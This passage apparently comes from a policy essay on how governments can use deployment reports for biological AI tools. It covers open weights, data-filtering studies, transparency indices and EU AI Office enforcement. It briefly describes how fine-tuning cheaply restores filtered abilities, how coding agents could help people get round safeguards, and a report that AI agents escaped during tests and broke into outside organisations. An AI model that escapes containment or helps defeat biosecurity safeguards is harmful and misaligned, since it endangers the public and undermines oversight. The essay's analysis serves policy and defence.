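One reply to the objection is that a freely downloadable model can still be hard to use. This is fairly convincing for the largest language models, which need expensive hardware. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. But cloud companies also offer such models through their own APIs, so a person without the hardware can open an account. That makes the model easier to misuse, but it also gives officials a company to question. The company can keep logs, screen requests and suspend accounts much as the original developer could, though it can't control people who run their own copies.

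Hardware is a much smaller obstacle for biological AI tools. Most of the tools in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier language model. The main obstacle is skill, since the user has to install the software, prepare the data and recognise a bad result.

AI may also be weakening the skill barrier. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that AI agents that write software could help people modify biological tools to get round safeguards, or even build harmful ones. Zakaria similarly argues that technical complexity doesn't make a tool safe, because connecting it to a general-purpose model could make it easier to misuse. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested were still inconsistent at running such tools, so the skill barrier hasn't disappeared. But it is a poor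 basis for deciding to release a model's weights, because the weights will remain public while agents probably improve.

Laboratory work is also difficult, as the Active Site trial showed, but this doesn't answer the objection, because someone who designs a protein has to make and test it whether the model is closed or open. The difficulty lowers the total risk without making the closed model's safeguards more effective.

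### What a developer can still decide

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control access afterwards, but its choices beforehand affect the risk. It can publish a weaker version and keep the strongest behind an API, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3. It can withhold the training data or code, which makes the model harder to rebuild or adapt. It can also have its own staff attack the model as an outsider would. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, to see how well the model resisted tampering.

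Developers also choose the licence. Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence won't deter someone planning an attack, but it can influence law-abiding companies, for example by requiring any company that hosts the model to screen biology requests.

Kimi K3 was also released in stages. Moonshot AI made it available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' testing bodies evaluated it jointly and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested its hacking ability, but the same arrangement could work for biology. Eleven days is long enough to put several thousand biology questions to a model and to test it with biological tools attached, though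 far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

A developer can also restrict some of a model's abilities more tightly than others. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a study of how well AI agents perform biological tasks related to biosecurity, recommends that developers suppress the ability to help people evade DNA screening in every version of a model. It suggests that they could offer tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments or programming laboratory robots.

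### How well leaving out dangerous data has worked

One of the most common safeguards for open-weight models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi, and the downloadable version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach more directly than earlier studies had. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with ESM-2's design in five sizes, some on all the available proteins and others on data with viral proteins removed. They compared how well the models could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations and work out which parts of a folded protein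 touch each other.

Filtering worked as intended at first. The filtered models generally did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on everything else, and the effect was larger in bigger models. At predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did between the smallest size and the largest. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

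However, further training on the missing kinds of data restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, although most of it is public. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might protect much larger models better. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model and measured its general performance on viral proteins, not its ability to cause harm.

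Filtering has held up somewhat better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that filtering removed much of a model's knowledge of topics that stood in for biological threats, with little effect on its general knowledge. On some tests the filtered model did no better than chance. Undoing the effects of filtering takes far more computing than undoing refusal training, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would still cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the necessary skill.

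The evidence on Evo 2 is less clear. The study that restored a modest ability to analyse a human virus had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it couldn't show how much ability the data exclusion had removed. Some of the ability may have survived. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research suggesting that harmful knowledge can persist in the model and that people can recover it with common techniques.

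*ViroBench* (2026) found that the largest version of Evo 2 classified viruses and identified their hosts about as well as models optimised for viral data. Another model did well even though its training data contained no viral sequences. According to the study, it could have learned from remnants of old viruses in the genomes of other organisms. But classifying a virus is much easier than designing one, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* notes that large biological models still predict the effects of mutations in viruses poorly.

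On this evidence, excluding data is worth doing but can't justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. It probably stops casual misuse, and it forces a determined person to find the data and learn how to train a model. It also makes the model less useful to honest users, because vaccine developers need the same abilities. An official who reads that a developer "excluded hazardous data" should ask what the developer left out and how the model performed after testers tried to restore the missing abilities.

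A developer could instead build two versions of one model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer can then remove. The developer could publish the reduced version and offer the complete one to vetted users.

Another possibility is to control the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) starts from the close link between a model's training data and its capabilities. Maiwald and colleagues' results support this link, since their models needed data on a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family and learned little from data on others. Such controls can't recover data that is already public, so they would mainly protect new experimental results.

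### What open release gives science

Openness has substantial benefits. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Scientists can adapt an open model to a problem its developers never considered, usually for much less than training a new one would cost. They do this often, as the 58 models built on ESM-2 show.

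Open models also help people whom access schemes serve badly. The biochemist in Kampala could run a small protein model on her own computer without persuading anyone that her company was legitimate. A hospital could analyse patients' data without sending it to an outside company.

Openness also makes it easier to check a developer's statements. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to rely on Z.ai's results or ask for access. Maiwald and colleagues could study data filtering partly because ESM-2's training code was well documented and the protein data was public. An official can therefore learn more about the capabilities of an open model than a closed one, but much less about its users.

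Governments can restrict some tools and leave others open. In the Global Risk Index, 29 of the 57 tools needed no immediate action, even though the researchers had deliberately picked advanced ones. NTI's framework also leaves the least risky tools open to everyone. Most biologists would lose little if governments questioned only the releases that tests showed to be dangerous.

### What an official can do with a report on an open model

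How much risk a new release adds depends on what people can already get. If a company publishes a protein-design tool that only does what three existing open tools can do, it adds almost no risk, and a short report is enough. But developers can misuse this argument by comparing an open model with a closed one, which understates the risk the open model adds. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had been available for six months, but people could use GPT-5.2 only under OpenAI's supervision.

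Small additions can also accumulate. If every developer compares its model with the best open one from the month before, each release looks harmless, yet together the additions could be considerable over two years. No single developer has much reason to track the total, but a government that received reports from all of them could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what was freely available in 2024.

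A report on open weights is most useful before release, when officials could still ask for more tests, a delay or a weaker version. If the developer released the model anyway, officials could still warn DNA synthesis companies about the kinds of design to expect. If the report came after release, they could only give the warning. Many developers of specialised tools have no legal duty to report, so at present officials often don't know about a release in time to ask for changes.

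The models that are already public don't make deployment reports pointless. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND roadmap on AI and biological weapons, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that open-source biological tools and data were more concerning than companies' proprietary ones, but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, the open releases that would matter most haven't happened yet, and officials could still influence them.

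The developer of a freely downloadable model could report who would be able to run it: what hardware it needs, how much training a person needs to get good results, whether an AI agent can operate it for them, and which companies plan to host it. That would be more useful than listing the intended users as "protein engineers", which would tell readers almost nothing.

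## Whether a government can rely on the reports and use them

Developers report on their own users and APIs, often before most of the users have arrived, so even an honest report can turn out to be wrong. Kolt and colleagues listed accidental and deliberate misreporting among the obstacles to their scheme. How much misreporting matters depends on whether anyone can catch the errors and whether officials would act on accurate information.

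### How a report can mislead

Suppose the protein-design company tells the government that 95% of the 5,000 people using its API are protein engineers. The company may be describing the users it hoped to attract rather than the ones it has. An auditor could check by picking 100 accounts at random and finding out who holds them. If 20 of the holders had nothing to do with protein engineering, the company's figure would almost certainly be wrong, because if it were right, a random sample would include that many less than once in a million times.

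The same audit would be almost useless for finding an attacker. If one of the 5,000 users is malicious, a random sample of 100 has a 2% chance of including that person, and even then their credentials may be convincing. An audit can show whether the developer has described its users correctly as a group, but the developer still has to watch for suspicious behaviour.

Usage statistics should cover requests as well as accounts. A company could truthfully report that 95% of its account holders are protein engineers even if five automated accounts generate most of the designs, on behalf of people the company knows nothing about.

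A report that is accurate when the company files it can also be out of date two months later. For example, after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, an official who still relied on the launch description would have badly underestimated how much biology Fable would discuss.

The EU's Code requires developers to update their reports after material changes, but the developer initially decides what counts as material. Officials could look for missed updates by comparing the report with a dated log of changes to the product. They could also open an ordinary account and quickly check for themselves whether the API accepts fine-tuning data or lets an agent connect. They would still need the company's records to learn how long it keeps its logs and who reads them.

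Resellers cause a different problem, because the developer may not know how many users they have or what they check. It could truthfully report a single customer, a start-up whose AI laboratory assistant has 20,000 users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, generally gave a company credit if it admitted that it lacked a piece of information and named the party that had it. Item four could work the same way, since an official who knows the reseller's name can ask it for the missing information.

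The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a dedicated channel through which companies that build products on a model can now report a developer's suspected breaches to the EU's AI Office. It also describes a secure tool for whistleblowers, which is probably more useful for uncovering deliberate misstatements. An employee may know that the "vetting" in a report consists of an automatic email check, whereas a reseller has little reason to reveal how little it knows about its users.

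Some errors come to light only because the company finds and publishes them, as Anthropic did with its contractors' unfiltered conversations. A government can't count on every company to do the same. It also can't wait for incident reports, because a serious biological incident would reveal the error only after the harm was done.

Outside evaluators could catch some errors earlier. But they often have little time and limited access to the model and information, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. An evaluator who receives only the public version of a model can't confirm what the developer has reported about the version for vetted biologists.

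### What developers disclose in practice

The Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what companies make public, and several of its 2025 indicators closely match item four. The indicators on users cover who may and may not use the model, how many people use the company's main products each month, how use divides between consumers and businesses, and which businesses are the largest customers. Those on deployment cover the stages of release, the five main distribution channels and any special access. Those on API design cover which agent protocols the model supports, what protections outside developers get, and how long the company keeps data.

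None of the 100 indicators separately covers users' scientific training, so a company could get a full score without revealing whether its customers are virologists or schoolchildren, the distinction Kolt and colleagues used as their example.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Scores fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. IBM scored 95 in 2025, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

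On average, companies earned 17.8 of the 36 points for what happens after release, compared with 9.2 of the 34 for the data, computing and other resources behind a model. But some of those 36 points are for publishing a usage policy, and Wan and colleagues found that actual usage and its effects were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Companies seem much more willing to publish rules about who may use a model than figures on who uses it.

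Signatories of the EU's Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release. With only 13 companies, this may only mean that more open companies were more likely to sign. The scores cover models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the index leaves out universities and non-profits, which make many of the specialised biological tools.

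Governments may know more than a low public score suggests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. It argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

The same paper compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a standard called STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) because developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge how good an evaluation was. The standard sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, and gives examples of good practice.

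STREAM covers the tests but not who will use the model. A test result applies only to the version that the developer tested. If a developer tests a chatbot and then sells an API that allows fine-tuning, even a perfect STREAM report on the chatbot could give officials false confidence about the API. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommended that developers report on safeguards separately for each major form in which they offer a model. It also recommended reporting results on shared benchmarks, including how often the safeguards stop harmless requests and how easily people can bypass them.

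GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards built around the model itself and largely neglect access controls and monitoring after release, which are the parts of the system that a deployment report describes. For now, officials often have to accept a company's description of its user checks without any measure of how well the checks work.

Two current model families show how much a company may publish about the three fields.

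| | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Fable is for everyone; organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos | Vetted organisations doing legitimate research, including academic laboratories and biodefence teams |
| Deployment strategy | One underlying model under two names, with stronger biology safeguards on Fable | US businesses from April 2026, eligible organisations worldwide from September, US academic laboratories from October |
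| API design | A classifier diverts some biology requests to a weaker model; Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default | Biodefence teams get the API, academic laboratories only the apps; the lower tier has stricter monitoring |

Both companies explain fairly well whom their models are for and in what order different groups get access. Their disclosures about API design have more gaps. For example, the detection rate for Fable's new classifier is missing. The information is scattered across system cards, announcements, application forms and help pages, which the companies revise at different times, so an official could easily combine a current page with an outdated one and describe a product that never existed.

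### The problems Kolt and colleagues foresaw

Kolt and colleagues identified eight obstacles. Four concern developers' reluctance to take part, and the others concern whether the scheme would work if they did. Some of their remedies now exist, mainly in Europe. (The table combines two obstacles, developers' lack of resources and governments' lack of capacity, because public funding is the proposed remedy for both.)

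| Problem | Proposed remedy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Differential disclosure, which means showing sensitive details only to officials, or only to some of them | In place in the EU |
| Damage to reputation | Removing the developer's name from what rivals and outside experts see | Not part of the EU's reporting scheme |
| Legal liability | Safe harbours that protect a company from being sued over what it reports | None apparent in the EU's AI Act or the two state laws |
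| Fear that rivals won't take part | Joint commitments, backed by deposits | Many companies have signed the EU's Code; it requires no deposit |
| Too few resources, in companies or government | Public funding | The EU and the US have paid for biological evaluations |
| Misreporting | Penalties and approved auditors | Fines in the EU since August 2026; the Commission can appoint independent experts |
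| Dangerous information leaking | Secure channels and careful choice of recipients | Confidentiality duties in the EU |

Differential disclosure is the most developed of these remedies. Under the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, officials may request only items of the standard documentation that are strictly necessary for their work, and everyone who receives them must respect their confidentiality. This should reassure companies, but it could hamper an official who has only a vague worry, because it's hard to show that a breakdown of users is strictly necessary before seeing any sign of a problem.

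Anonymity matters less for item four than for accident reports. Only officials would see the entry, and Kolt and colleagues thought that trustworthy officials should know which company it came from. They also recognised that readers can sometimes guess the developer from the evaluations. A description of an API would probably make the developer even easier to identify.

The lack of safe harbours is more serious. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose safety tests might discourage some developers from testing rigorously, because a company that finds no problems has none to disclose. The same could happen with user checks. Suppose one company verifies all its customers and reports 30 accounts with false affiliations, while another does no checks and reports none. The second company's report would look better even though its safeguards are worse. Officials could reduce this incentive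 by asking every developer how many accounts it checked, and by treating developers more leniently for finding a problem than for failing to check.

Penalties for misreporting now have some force in Europe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in effect since 10 August 2026 covers how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine. These experts differ from the auditors Kolt and colleagues had in mind. They take part in evaluations of a model, which can show what the model does but not who uses it. Somebody would have to examine the company's accounts and logs to verify a list of users.

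A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the AI Office's contract for biological evaluations and will monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, so GovAI works for the AI Office while publishing advice on what the office should require. The contract may not fund staff to read deployment reports and follow them up.

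Kolt and colleagues wanted the government bodies that receive reports to handle information securely, be technically competent, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent. The AI Office now has the legal authority and is buying some of the technical competence. It is harder to tell from outside whether it has enough staff to follow up on reports about biology.

### What an official would do with the information

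If the protein-design company reports in January that it will let 40 approved laboratories fine-tune its model starting in March, an official could respond in several ways.

The official's most direct option is to ask for more tests. The company may have tested only the standard model, so the official could ask it to fine-tune a copy on the kinds of data that customers are likely to use and repeat the tests before March. Without the report, the official wouldn't have known that more tests were needed.

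The official could also pass the plan to a biosecurity agency, which might know something about the 40 laboratories that the company doesn't. The agency may have inspected one of them recently and found poor containment, or have reason to suspect that another is a front.

If the tests caused concern, the official could ask the company to accept conditions, such as inspecting customers' training data or limiting initial access to five laboratories. Under EU law, the AI Office could require such conditions only if the model counted as general-purpose and posed systemic risk. A protein-design tool probably wouldn't meet both criteria.

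Finally, the official could compare the company with its competitors. If three similar tools don't allow fine-tuning, the official could reasonably ask why this one should. Capabilities are harder to compare because developers use different scales. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle biological requests, reports that OpenAI puts GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, while Anthropic places Opus 4.8 below the higher of its own two thresholds. An official can't tell from these labels which model would help a given user more.

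GovAI pointed out in October 2026 that officials also have little information about how companies monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, before or after a model's release. An official who asks a company to meet a condition in January may therefore not know in June whether the company has followed up on the alerts it received.

### What governments have done so far

The AI Office has strong powers on paper. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can request documents and information, then escalate to demanding access to a model, requiring a developer to reduce risks, and restricting or recalling a model. The European Commission says its first choice is still private "technical compliance dialogues", but it may use formal powers when those are not enough.

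The Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts can also prompt action by voting, by simple majority, to issue an alert about a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes, and can lead it to designate the model as posing systemic risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* linked the timing to recent cybersecurity incidents at several large AI laboratories.

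According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission also asked how developers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow up the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The monitoring question is the closest any known request has come to item four, but nothing suggests it was about biology in particular.

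Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is mildly encouraging for the reporting view, because it shows that the office reads what companies send and will reject an inadequate answer.

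In the hacking cases, the agents escaped during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts the testing of models outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the office might also have trouble demanding information about a biology model that a company's own scientists were testing before release.

No public case shows the AI Office acting on information about how a developer deployed a model with biological risks, and there appears to be none for CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. The nearest example is their joint assessment of Kimi K3 around the time of its staged release, but they were testing its hacking ability. The US issued its export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a way around the safeguards, not a deployment report. Even the Scientific Panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026 was about loss of control over AI models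 and related technical developments, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, its dialogues are private, and its officials must keep companies' information confidential. If an official had persuaded a developer to delay fine-tuning for biologists, outsiders might never hear about it. For the same reasons, nobody outside government can yet show that deployment reports have reduced biological risk. The AI Office could help by publishing how many times it asked for changes because of biological risk, without naming the companies.

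### A sample report entry

The protein-design company could fill in the three fields with answers that commit it to almost nothing, or with answers that let an official find errors. All the details are invented. Carter and Butchello might rate the model as medium or high risk, so the company offers it only to vetted laboratories.

| Field | Vague version | Version an official could check |
|---|---|---|
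| Intended users | Protein engineers and other qualified researchers | Protein engineers at vetted laboratories. On 1 November we had 5,000 users at 310 laboratories. We checked every laboratory but only 1,200 individuals. One reseller serves about 700 more people and holds their names. |
| Deployment strategy | A responsible, phased release | The weights stay private. We admit up to 50 laboratories a month, and pause if over 1% of accounts trigger a serious alert. We will give 30 days' notice before allowing fine-tuning. |
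| API design | A secure API with industry-standard safeguards | Each account can request 500 designs a day. Agents must use a named person's account. We screen every design and keep records for 12 months. Two biologists review alerts. In October they handled 64, suspended three accounts and took a median of nine hours. |

An official could check most of the second version fairly easily. They could sample accounts to see whether the users are protein engineers, ask the reseller to confirm that it has 700 customers, and test whether an account stops working at the 501st design. They could also check the October log, which should contain 64 alerts.

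The detailed version also shows weaknesses that the vague one would leave out. The company has relied on laboratories to vouch for 3,800 of its users. If everyone used their full allowance, the API would produce 2.5 million designs a day, yet the two biologists saw only 64 alerts in a month. Either most people use the tool very little or the screen rarely flags anything. The official would next ask which of these is true.
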